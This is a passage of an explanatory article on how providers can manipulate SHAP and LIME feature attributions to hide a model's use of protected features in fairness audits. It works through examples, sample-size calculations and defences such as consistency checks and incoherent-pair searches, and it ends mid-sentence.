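# Defences against manipulated feature attributions in model audits

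## What does a feature attribution tell an auditor?

A feature attribution is a number that represents how much one input feature contributed to a model's score. When a lender's model rates an applicant above the average, the attributions divide the difference among income, years in work, age and the model's other inputs. Auditors use these numbers to check whether a model relies on a protected feature, meaning one it should not use, such as sex or race.

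Two methods, SHAP and LIME, recur in this field. SHAP is a family of algorithms and a software library that compute or estimate Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. LIME fits a simple linear model to the audited model's outputs around one input. Neither needs the model's code, so an outsider can apply both to a commercial system. But the attributions are computed from outputs that the audited organisation supplies, and since 2020 researchers have shown several ways in which it can make a protected feature look harmless. Others have proposed defences that compare outputs that should agree, compute the attributions differently, or rely on evidence that the organisation does not control.

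### The audit

The provider is the organisation that runs the model and answers the auditor's queries. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a typical case, in which a company uses a model to make decisions about customers, patients or employees. The auditor has black-box access, which means the auditor can send inputs and see outputs through a programming interface or a web form, but cannot see the model's code, weights or training data. The auditor also does not know what type of model it is. The provider does not know which explanation method the auditor uses or when the audit takes place, and learns only what the queries reveal. The auditor collects a separate set of reference records, which probably overlap very little with the provider's training data.

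These assumptions are fairly favourable to the auditor. A provider that gets notice of the audit, or supplies the reference records itself, has more room to interfere.

Different kinds of model return different outputs when queried. A scoring function turns a record into a number, such as an estimated probability that an applicant will repay a loan. A classifier applies a cut-off to the score and returns a decision, such as approving the loan if the score is 0.5 or above. A ranking model scores everyone on a list and sorts them, so each person's result depends on who else is on the list. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave a ranking unchanged, but it could push many applicants over a classifier's cut-off. In Carmichael and Scheirer's setting, the auditor of a classifier sees only the decision, not the score, which changes what the attributions mean, as an example below will show.

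Demand for explanations comes from people a model has turned down and the bodies that act for them. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues that people cannot detect discrimination in credit, insurance, employment or housing without knowing how the decision was made. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22), which concerned a woman whom an algorithm had judged too unreliable financially for a phone contract, the Court of Justice read the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used a high-risk system to make a decision about them, where other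 EU law does not already provide the same right. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. But an amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, Article 86 applies but the classification rules it depends on do not, so it is hard to say how much it helps a rejected applicant yet. The article prescribes no explanation method, but an auditor might use tools such as SHAP and LIME to check whether a company's account of its model is true.

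### Shapley values

The Shapley value dates from 1953 and defines how much each player in a group deserves of a sum they earn together. For a model, the features are the players and the score is the sum. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea through orderings, in which features join the group one at a time. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the group's value when i joins, taken over every possible ordering.

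The formula does the same job without listing the orders:

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

- φ(i) is the attribution of feature i, and d is the number of features.
- S is a coalition, a subset of the features. The sum Σ runs over every coalition that does not contain i, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the value of the coalition, and v(S ∪ {i}) is its value once i has joined. The difference in the square brackets is the marginal contribution of i to S.
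- w(S) is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features that come before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after. The weights add up to 1.

The formula leaves open what v(S) should be. A model that expects twenty features has no output for a record with only six of them, so something has to fill the gaps. The usual choice is

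v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here f is the model, x_S contains the explained person's values for the features in S, and X_rest contains values for the remaining features, taken from background data (a sample of other people's records). E is the average over that sample. The method keeps the person's values for the features in the coalition S, fills in the rest from each background record in turn, queries the model each time, and averages the scores.

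With this choice, the value of the empty coalition is the average score over the background data, and the value of the full coalition is the person's actual score. In any order of arrival, the marginal contributions add up to the difference between these two values, so the features' attributions add up to the person's score minus the average score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, call this property local accuracy. They show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

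A small invented model, f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1p, shows the arithmetic. Features a and b are permitted, and p is protected. The person whose score is being explained has the value 1 on all three, and each feature has a mean of 0.5 in the background data. The person's score is 1.0 and the average score is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide among the features. The table shows the effect of adding p to each coalition.

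| Coalition before p joins | Average score without p | Average score with p | Marginal contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1/3 |
| a | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1/6 |
| b | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1/6 |
| a and b | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1/3 |

The marginal contribution of p is 0.05 every time, so its attribution is 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.30 for a and 0.15 for b, and the three add up to 0.50, as they should. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee also give a shortcut, which is to multiply the feature's weight by the difference between the person's value and the mean. For p, that is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. An auditor with black-box access cannot use the shortcut because they cannot see the weights.

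When features interact, a feature's marginal contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. If the last term of the model is replaced with 0.1 × a × p, the protected feature p counts only for people who have a. If a and p are each 1 in half of the background records, independently of one another, p contributes 0.025 when added before a and 0.05 when added after. The weighted average is 0.0375, which matches neither marginal contribution.

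An attribution describes a model and a reference population together. In the linear example, a person with p = 0 gets −0.05 for the protected feature, and two people who differ only in p are 0.10 apart. The attributions of p average to zero over the background data because positive and negative values cancel, so an auditor who wants a figure for the whole model has to average their absolute values or compare groups. For the same model and the same person, an auditor who uses all applicants as the reference population will generally get different attributions from one who uses approved applicants, even if both calculate correctly. Under the usual value function, a feature that the model never uses gets exactly zero, even if another feature, such as occupation, is a proxy for it.

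A feature's attribution also depends on which output the auditor explains. Suppose that the provider of the earlier linear model reveals only a yes or a no, and that each feature is 1 in half of the background records, independently of the others. With a cut-off of 0.95, only people with all three features get a yes, and each feature, including p, has an attribution of about 0.29 for the decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone with feature a gets a yes and everyone else gets a no, so p has an attribution of exactly zero. The scores are the same in both cases, and p's attribution for the score is 0.05 in both. In a ranking model, neither the attribution for the score nor the one for the decision directly explains a person's position, because the formula doesn't include the other people on the list.

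### Why SHAP estimates

With d features there are 2 to the power d coalitions. The example has three features, so its 8 coalitions fit in a table. Twenty features make 1,048,576 coalitions, and each needs its own average over the background data. Even with only 100 background records, an exact calculation for one person would take more than 100 million queries, which few providers would allow and few auditors could afford.

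SHAP therefore estimates. One approach, older than SHAP itself, draws a sample instead of working through every case. Lundberg and Lee's own method for black boxes, Kernel SHAP, treats the task as a regression. It takes a set of coalitions, obtains a value for each from the model, and fits a linear model in which each feature is either in or out. The coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression returns the exact Shapley values, provided that it covers all the coalitions and gives a coalition with s members the weight

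(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weights favour the extremes. With ten features, a coalition of one or of nine has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has about 0.0014, seventy times less. Very small coalitions show what a feature does almost alone, and very large ones show what it adds when nearly everything else is in place.

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions. In practice, this becomes a constraint that the fitted attributions must add up to the score minus the average score. The constraint guarantees this sum however few coalitions went into the estimate, so a correct sum should give an auditor little reassurance about the individual attributions. An error in the protected feature's share can go unnoticed in the sum because an opposite error elsewhere cancels it.

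Lundberg and Lee also describe faster versions for particular kinds of model, such as linear models and neural networks. These versions require access to the model's internals, so they are of little use in a black-box audit.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, published LIME a year before SHAP. They start from the observation that a model can be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. The procedure runs as follows:

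1. Describe the input x as a list of components that are present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Create many altered versions by switching off a random selection of the components.
3. Translate each version back into a full input z and record the model's answer f(z).
4. Give each version a weight according to its closeness to x.
5. Choose a small number K of components and fit a linear model to the answers by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

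In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered versions, and z′ is the present-or-absent description of z. The squared term measures how far the simple model's output is from the black box's. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original input grows, and σ sets how fast. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model with more than K non-zero coefficients, so a feature outside the chosen K gets no attribution. They pick the K features with Lasso, a form of regression that forces weak coefficients to zero. With 5,000 altered versions, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

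In the linear example, if "absent" means a value of 0 and K is at least three, LIME returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are twice the Shapley values. LIME measures how much the score drops when a feature is switched off, whereas the Shapley value measures the distance from an average person. An auditor who sets a limit for acceptable reliance on a protected feature, such as 0.05, has to specify which method it applies to.

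The two methods are still closely related. Carmichael and Scheirer write both as the same minimisation problem, which fits a linear model to the black box's outputs on a set of altered inputs. The methods differ in the weights and the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee point out that those weights do not recover the Shapley values, and that LIME's attributions need not add up to any particular total.

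The output f(z) in LIME can be a probability or a yes-or-no decision, so LIME too can be used when a provider reveals only its model's decisions. Decisions give LIME less information than probabilities, because a change in the score doesn't alter the decision unless it crosses the cut-off.

### Artificial queries

SHAP and LIME both test what a model does when a feature is missing by altering a real record and running the model on the result. Many of these altered records, or artificial queries, describe people who could not exist. For example, an applicant might be 62 and have spent 35 years in the same job. For the coalition that contains only the years in the job, SHAP fills in every other feature from the background data. If the background record belongs to a 19-year-old student, the model is run on a 19-year-old with 35 years of service. Frye and colleagues call this splicing, and note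 that it would be justified only if all the features were independent. They seldom are in real data, where age is correlated with length of employment, and income with the size of the loan.

Of the 2 to the power d coalitions of d features, only two lead to queries about real people: the full coalition, which gives the explained person, and the empty one, which gives the background records. All the others combine values from two people. A marginal contribution compares two neighbouring coalitions, so if the model has at least two features, every comparison includes at least one such mixture. An auditor who uses the ordinary value function therefore cannot work out a protected feature's attribution from the model's treatment of real people alone. Frye and colleagues propose filling the gaps only with values that fit the rest of the record, which requires knowing how the features depend on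 each other. LIME's altered versions of the input have the same defect, because LIME switches off components at random, without regard to which combinations occur in life.

A model's answers to such artificial queries directly affect no one. Nobody is 19 with 35 years of service, so nobody will complain if the model refuses such a person, and a strange answer doesn't reduce the provider's accuracy on real customers. But the attributions depend on these answers, their averages and the background data used to build the queries, and a provider can interfere at each of these points. It can answer artificial queries differently from queries about real people, as Carmichael and Scheirer describe. It can change the scores within a list without changing the averages behind the Shapley values, as *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) proves. It can also leave the model unchanged and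 supply unrepresentative background data. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) found that this was enough to lower the attribution of a sensitive feature without detection.

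## Why can a small score difference matter when its attribution is near zero?

Attributions have the same units as the scores they explain. But the person being scored cares about getting the loan or the interview, and that depends on a cut-off or on other people's scores.

A hypothetical example with four applicants shows how much a small score difference can matter when its attribution is near zero. An auditor sends the records of A, B, C and D to a provider's model one at a time, then sends the same records again as a single list. A and C belong to one group, and B and D to another.

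| Applicant | Group | Score alone | Score in the list | Change | Rank by score alone | Rank in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 4 | 3 |

Both sets of scores average 0.7325, and the mean absolute change between them is 0.035. But an employer with one place to offer would give it to A using the first set and to B using the second.

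### Scores, ranks and cut-offs

*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) collects several ways to measure a change in a ranking. For the four applicants, these give rather different impressions. Two of the six pairs have changed order, nobody has moved more than one position, and all four positions have a new occupant. Whether the change affects who gets in depends on the number of places. With one place, B replaces A, and with three places, D replaces C. With two places, A and B get them either way. If applicants are approved by a cut-off instead, the effect depends on where it is set. At 0.89 the only approval passes from A to B, while at 0.7 no decision changes.

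Positions in a ranking matter even without a cutoff, because people who read a list pay most attention to the top. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a common formula in which the attention a person gets at position j is proportional to 1/log(1 + j). In its example, three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The groups' average scores differ by only 0.03, but the formula gives the women about 45% less attention than the men (the figure in the paper's text is 30%). For the four applicants, the same formula gives A 37% less attention after a loss of 0.02 in score, but C only 14% less after a larger loss of 0.05.

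Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *ShaRP*, argue that methods which explain scores, including SHAP, can only partly explain ranks. They compute Shapley values for the rank itself, or for membership of the top k, by putting each altered record back into the list and finding its new rank. Score and rank attributions can differ a lot. For Texas A&M University, which came 34th of 189 in a ranking of computer science departments by publications, interdisciplinary research contributed most to the score, but systems research contributed most to the rank. In one model that ranked job applicants, race accounted for roughly 400 positions in a test set of 2,000 for much of the list, which is easier to judge than a fraction of a score. Rank attributions can take longer to compute. For a ranking of 1,397 universities, an exact calculation took 0.42 seconds per university, compared with 0.01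 for the score.

Rank attributions would help with A, B, C and D only if the auditor took the ranks from the provider's own list. If the auditor worked out the ranks from scores obtained one at a time, A would still come first.

### What averages leave out

Suppose the four applicants are the background data and the auditor's software sends them to the model together. The value of the empty coalition, which is their average score, is 0.7325 whether the model returns the first set of scores or the second, because the average doesn't depend on which applicant has which score.

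The same holds for the other coalitions. If a model uses group membership only to decide who receives which of a fixed set of scores, each coalition's average score is the same as it would be if the model ignored the group. The marginal contribution of group membership is then zero for every coalition, so its attribution, which is a weighted average of these contributions, is also zero. Using every coalition or a larger background sample doesn't help, because the true value of the attribution is zero.

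Other summaries have the same weakness. The average rank of four applicants is 2.5 in any order, and if there is only one place, the number of successful applicants is one whoever gets it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) makes the related point that recruitment software can do well on an overall measure of ranking quality while systematically demoting one demographic version of the same candidates.

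Splitting the average by group reveals the change in the example. Group 1's mean falls from 0.75 when the auditor asks about each person alone to 0.715 in the list, a change of −0.035, while group 2's mean rises by the same amount, from 0.715 to 0.75. But group averages can also hide changes that affect outcomes, because losses near the cut-off can be cancelled out by gains far from it, which affect nobody's outcome.

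Even a perfect explanation would report small attributions. If it traced the entire change in score to group membership, the attribution would be 0.02 in absolute terms for A and B and 0.05 for C and D. These numbers are correct, but they are in units of score, so an auditor would be wrong to read them as a measure of harm.

### Crowded scores

How many people a small shift affects depends on how many have scores close to the cut-off. For a narrow band, the number is roughly

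people affected = number of people × density of scores at the cut-off × size of the shift

Suppose 10,000 applicants face a cut-off of 0.7 and all their scores shift by 0.02. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1 and about 200 people cross the cut-off. If they are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, the density is 5 and about 1,000 people cross it, although the attribution is 0.02 in both cases. If the shift applies only to a group that makes up half of the applicants, half as many people cross in each case.

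Nearly tied scores are common in real rankings. In the computer science ranking that Pliatsika and colleagues studied, many departments in the lower part of the list had such scores. The features' contributions to those scores were small and hard to tell apart, but the departments still held different ranks. In a user study with 13 participants, one person who had seen only score explanations wondered what separated a 1.05 from a 1.08. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) points out that a ranking must put near-equal items in some order and can turn a small difference in merit into a large difference in return.

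Gaps of this size also occur in deployed systems. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested a commercial language model, GPT-4.1-mini, on guessing people's professions from their biographies. The model's AUC, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, differed between groups by about 0.02 to 0.045. The study counted the queries an auditor needs to estimate such a gap to within 0.02 or to within 0.05, which is larger than the gap itself.

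### How many observations a small attribution needs

Attributions vary from person to person, so an auditor who wants to show that a small average is not a fluke needs enough of them. The usual approximation for a single average is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

- δ is the average difference that the auditor wants to detect.
- σ is the standard deviation of the observations.
- 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true average is zero.
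- 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, n is (2.8 × 10)² = 784. Halving the difference to 0.01 quadruples the sample to 3,136, while detecting a difference of 0.05 takes only about 125 observations. If the auditor compares two separate groups with the same standard deviation, each group must be twice as large, which means 1,568 people per group for a difference of 0.02.

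Each observation is one person's attribution, which takes many queries to compute. At 5,000 queries per person, a sample of 784 people requires 3.92 million. Using fewer queries per person makes the attributions noisier. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) note in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that SHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so running the same method twice on the same person can rank the features differently. That noise adds to σ and increases the required sample size further.

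The auditor also has to choose the right average. The mean change over all four applicants is exactly zero, so no sample of similar applicants would be large enough to distinguish it from zero. Within one group, the mean change is 0.035 in absolute value, and with σ = 0.2 about 256 observations would be enough to detect it.

Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but creates another problem. If a feature has no effect and each attribution contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean absolute attribution is about 0.016, so noise looks like reliance on the feature. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals for this kind of average. Standard methods break down at zero, where the absolute value has a kink and where an auditor of a protected feature most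 needs precision. They therefore replace the absolute value with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as the data grow. But their intervals describe how features relate to outcomes in the population, so an auditor would have to adapt them to a fixed model that a provider runs.

It may be impossible to collect enough data on small groups. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how many refusals a group needs before a test on decisions can establish discrimination at the 5% level. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, the test needs at least six refusals in a group of ten. If the model refuses 90% overall, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are refused.

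### Fixed limits in audit rules

A simple audit rule flags a protected feature if its attribution exceeds a fixed number, such as 0.05. *FairSHAP* (2025), a method that edits data to make models fairer, applies a threshold of 0.05 to Shapley values to choose which entries to modify. A threshold that works for that purpose may not be suitable for deciding whether a model passes an audit.

The model in the four-applicant example passes with a limit of 0.05, since its mean absolute change is 0.035 and even the changes for C and D only reach the limit. Collecting more data would make such a model more likely to pass. Suppose the true average change for one group is 0.035 and σ is again 0.2. With 100 people, the estimate exceeds 0.05 by chance in about 23% of audits. With 784 people, it does so in about 2%.

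Lowering the limit also increases false alarms. With a limit of 0.01 and 100 people, an auditor would flag about 62% of models whose true average is zero. Ferrara and colleagues criticise fixed thresholds for fairness measures on similar grounds, because they treat a group of 10 like a group of 10,000 and can overlook minor disparities in large groups. They replace the threshold with a significance test that takes account of the group's size. The test accounts for chance, but with a large enough sample it will detect a difference too small to change anyone's outcome, so an auditor still has to decide what size of difference is acceptable.

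An auditor can set the largest acceptable score shift by deciding how many changed decisions to tolerate. If the limit is 100 among the 10,000 applicants, the largest acceptable shift is 0.01 when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.002 when they are spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.8. By the formula above, detecting an average shift of 0.002 takes 78,400 observations. Comparing decisions directly can require far less data. If 1% of decisions change when the auditor submits applicants in a list instead of alone, submitting 300 records both ways gives a 95% chance of finding at least one changed decision.

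Other rules flag a protected feature only if it ranks among the most important, say in the top five. If anything, these seem worse to me than limits on attribution size, because a feature's rank depends on all the other features.

A protected feature ranked eleventh by attribution can still change a score enough to determine who gets the last loan. Ranks are also unstable. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that recording age differently moved age from first to fifth place in one person's explanation, although the model was unchanged.

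Correlated features add to the instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two features that are closely correlated and about equally important, one of them a proxy for a protected feature. If a provider trains the model twice from different random starting points, audits of the two versions reach opposite conclusions about the proxy half the time. In one example, a zip code drops from third place to eighth after retraining. The paper proposes training many models and combining their attributions, which an auditor with only black-box access cannot do.

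### Candidate defences

In *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, Yuan and Dasgupta list several possible defences against changes that preserve averages, but have reservations about nearly all of them. Explanation methods could include consistency checks, which compare answers that should agree. But they expect many changes to escape these checks where providers relax or drop the consistency requirement, as with ranking models and models that keep learning. There may be a legitimate reason for a ranking model to score the same item differently depending on the other items being ranked.

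They next suggest computing SHAP from incomplete coalitions (only some of the possible subsets of features) and using another method such as LIME. They warn that detection remains difficult when the score difference is small relative to the scale of the scores. In their experiments, SHAP and LIME both gave near-zero attribution for the smallest change they tested.

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, followed up this work and again obtained a SHAP attribution of effectively zero for a protected feature, in a model trained on a dataset of 520 patients. One small dataset is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, but one counterexample is enough for their conclusion that a weak attribution does not establish fairness. They also think consistency checks might catch the changes in the earlier study.

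Yuan and Dasgupta also propose rescaling the scores to spread out close values, but they caution that this distorts the model's behaviour and may make the explanation less usable. Finally, they suggest that developers and auditors communicate about which outcome counts as better, and they leave the cost of this to future work.

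## What do repeated, regrouped and paired queries reveal?

The consistency check, the first defence on Yuan and Dasgupta's list, needs no new explanation method. When a provider claims to score each applicant on their own record, without regard to sex or race, the auditor can make at least five comparisons between answers that should agree if the claim is true.

| Check | What changes between the queries | What a difference suggests |
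|---|---|---|
| Same record twice | Only the time | The answer depends on chance or timing |
| Alone and in a list | Whether other records come with it | The score depends on other people |
| Reordered list | The order of the records | The score depends on position |
| Other companions | Who else is on the list | The score depends on who they are |
| Protected feature changed | Only sex, race or the like | The model uses the protected feature |

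Only the last check tests the protected feature itself. The first four can show that the provider's description of its model is wrong, but not why it is wrong. A model that penalises one group in the same way every time passes all four.

### The four applicants again

Suppose the provider's model in the four-applicant example is deterministic. An auditor who sends A's record alone always gets 0.90, and sending the whole list always gives 0.88 for A, so repeating either query reveals nothing. Comparing the single-record results with the list results reveals a change for all four applicants. This takes five queries, one for each record and one for the list.

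An auditor who has already computed SHAP attributions from single-record queries needs only the list. By local accuracy, the score implied by a person's attributions is their sum plus the four applicants' average of 0.7325.

| Applicant | Sum of attributions | Implied score | Score in the list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1675 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.1475 | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| C | −0.1325 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
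| D | −0.1825 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

The gaps are the same as in the direct comparison because the implied score is A's score when queried alone. An auditor who reported both comparisons as separate failures would be counting one piece of evidence twice. The sum is still useful because Kernel SHAP forces it to be exact, so errors in the individual attributions don't affect the check, even when the protected feature's attribution is near zero. But the check depends on how the software collects its answers. If it took A's score from the list, the attributions would add up to the list score and the gap would disappear.

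The auditor also has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. A tolerance of 0.03 would flag C and D but pass A and B, who are competing for first place. If the provider rounds its scores to one decimal, A and B both get 0.9 whether scored alone or in the list, so the auditor can't see that they swapped places.

The auditor can change the list's members to find out what about them affects a score. Suppose A scores 0.90 in a list with C and 0.88 in a list with B. This regrouping shows that A's companions matter, but it can't trace the effect to the protected feature, group, because B and C also differ in other ways. The auditor therefore makes a paired copy of B that differs only in group, and submits A with the copy. If A's score returns to 0.90, B's group lowered it.

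### How many records to check

Suppose a provider alters its answers for a share q of all records. The auditor draws records at random and runs a check on each that always recognises an altered answer. One such probe misses with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent, m probes all miss with probability (1 − q)^m, so the chance of catching at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − q)^m

Solving for m gives the number of probes needed for a chosen level of confidence.

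| Share altered | Probes for 95% confidence | Probes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A probe takes at least two queries, so 99% confidence requires at least 918 queries at a share of 1% and more than 9,000 at 0.1%. The number of probes doesn't depend on the size of the audited population, so an auditor needs about as many for a bank with ten million customers as for one with a hundred thousand.

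An auditor with a good guess about where the alterations are can use fewer probes than random sampling requires. If 1% of applicants get altered answers and all of them are in the tenth closest to the cut-off, sampling only from that tenth raises q to 10% and reduces the number of probes to 44. But if the auditor guesses wrong and samples only where there are no alterations, no number of probes will find any.

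If a provider alters one list in a hundred, the records within a list are not independent, because each list is altered either entirely or not at all. The auditor then needs 459 lists, even if each contains a hundred records.

If 459 random probes find no altered answers, the auditor can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of answers are altered. But just under 1% of a million applicants is still almost 10,000 people.

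### When the answers vary by chance

So far, any difference between two answers has counted as a failure. Many models give slightly different answers to the same query for innocent reasons, and the auditor then has to compare averages. The formula from the previous section applies, doubled because there are two averages to estimate:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one answer, and n is the number of repeats in each condition. If σ equals the difference sought, n is 15.7, so the auditor needs about 16 repeats alone and 16 in the list. If σ is five times the difference, n is 392.

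This kind of noise depends a lot on settings. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a language model judge scored 30 responses five times each at three temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The standard deviation of its scores for the same response averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. To detect a shift of half a point in this judge's scores, an auditor would need one query per condition at temperature 0, 22 at 0.5 and 64 at 1. The judge's average scores tracked the true levels equally well at all three temperatures, so a provider might see little reason to remove the noise.

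Testing many records also increases the number of repeats each one needs. With 459 records and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an auditor should expect about 23 false alarms from an honest provider. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%, the auditor must replace 1.96 with 3.87. When noise and difference are equal, this requires 45 repeats per condition, or 41,310 queries in all. The auditor can use fewer queries by testing every record a few times and repeating the check with fresh queries only for the records that stand out, although a small first round will miss some of the altered ones.

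### Incoherent pairs

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) formalises the check that changes only the protected feature. It compares a remote model to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their white shoes. A person turned away can't disprove the stated reason on their own, but if someone else gets in wearing white shoes, the shoes were not the reason.

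Le Merrer and Trédan divide a model's input features into permitted and protected ones. They call a classifier legitimate if changing only the protected features never changes its decision. An incoherent pair is two inputs that have the same value for every permitted feature but receive different decisions. By these definitions, a classifier is legitimate if and only if it has no incoherent pairs.

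A single incoherent pair is therefore enough to show that a model's decisions depend on a protected feature, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same record and that the auditor knows every feature it uses. Le Merrer and Trédan also treat such a pair as proof that the provider has falsified its explanations, but that follows only if the provider has denied using the feature. An insurer that openly charges by age, for example, would produce incoherent pairs even though its explanations were honest.

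They also prove that a single explanation can never reveal that it is false. For any person and either decision, exactly half of the rules that use only permitted features give that person that decision, because every rule that accepts the person can be paired with one that reverses all its decisions. A provider can explain one of these rules instead of its real model. The explanation will match both the person's record and the decision, so someone who sees only their own case can't detect the substitution.

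Collecting more cases helps only if some of them conflict. If no two people have the same permitted features, some legitimate rule, however strange, will always fit the decisions about them. Explanations that give a general reason are easier to refute. If a bouncer turns a guest away and claims to refuse everyone in white shoes, letting in another guest in white shoes contradicts him, even if the two guests have nothing else in common. SHAP attributions contain no such general rule, so a second case can't contradict them as directly.

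Failing to find an incoherent pair doesn't prove that none exist unless the auditor has searched every possible input. A model with 20 permitted yes-or-no features and one protected feature has 1,048,576 candidate pairs, which an auditor might be able to check. With 40 permitted features, there are more than a trillion. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that people who use an audited service mostly want proof that discrimination is absent, which this method can't efficiently provide. A random search that finds no incoherent pairs does limit how common they can be among the records sampled, as in the 459-probe example.

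Like Shapley values, even a complete search would miss discrimination through a permitted proxy such as occupation, because both members of a pair have the same occupation.

### The German Credit test

To see how hard the search is in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank clients by 24 features and classifies each as a good or bad risk. The networks were about 77% accurate on data not used in training. They were not designed to discriminate or conceal anything, so the test measures how often ordinary models react to four features that the study counts as protected: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner.

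In one version, the researchers picked a client at random and gave one of the four features a random value, such as an age between 18 and 100. They did this 500 times for each network, and 8.09% of the altered profiles got a different decision from the original. In the other version, they took 50 clients and replaced each one's protected features with those of each of the other 49 in turn. This produced fewer incoherent pairs, 4.25% when they replaced all four features together and a smaller share when they replaced one at a time.

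| Feature replaced | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed for 99% confidence (Le Merrer and Trédan) | Pairs needed by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | about 245 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | about 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | about 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | about 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | about 106 |

Le Merrer and Trédan don't explain how they calculated their counts, which are all between 13% and 100% higher than the simple formula gives. Differences between the 30 networks would raise the counts, but they wouldn't explain why employment needs more pairs than age even though incoherent pairs are more common for employment. The formula's figures seem safer to rely on, though they also come with a caveat.

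The percentages are averages across networks, but an auditor examines only one. For all four features together, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points. In a network one standard deviation below the average, 1.12% of pairs are incoherent, so 106 pairs would expose the network only about 70% of the time. The auditor would need 409 pairs for 99% confidence.

The method partly explains the difference between the two versions. When the researchers replaced one client's sex with another's, the two clients often had the same sex, so nothing changed. An auditor who always picks a different value wastes no queries this way. However, random values produce unlikely profiles, and Le Merrer and Trédan warn that a provider may notice. The next section covers whether an auditor can tell that the provider is answering such queries differently, for example by comparing neighbouring records.

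Larger disparities are much easier to find. Le Merrer and Trédan relate incoherent pairs to the disparity ratio α, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose that the protected feature is the whole cause of the disparity, and that anyone approved as a member of the disadvantaged group would also be approved as a member of the other. Then the chance that a random pair is incoherent is

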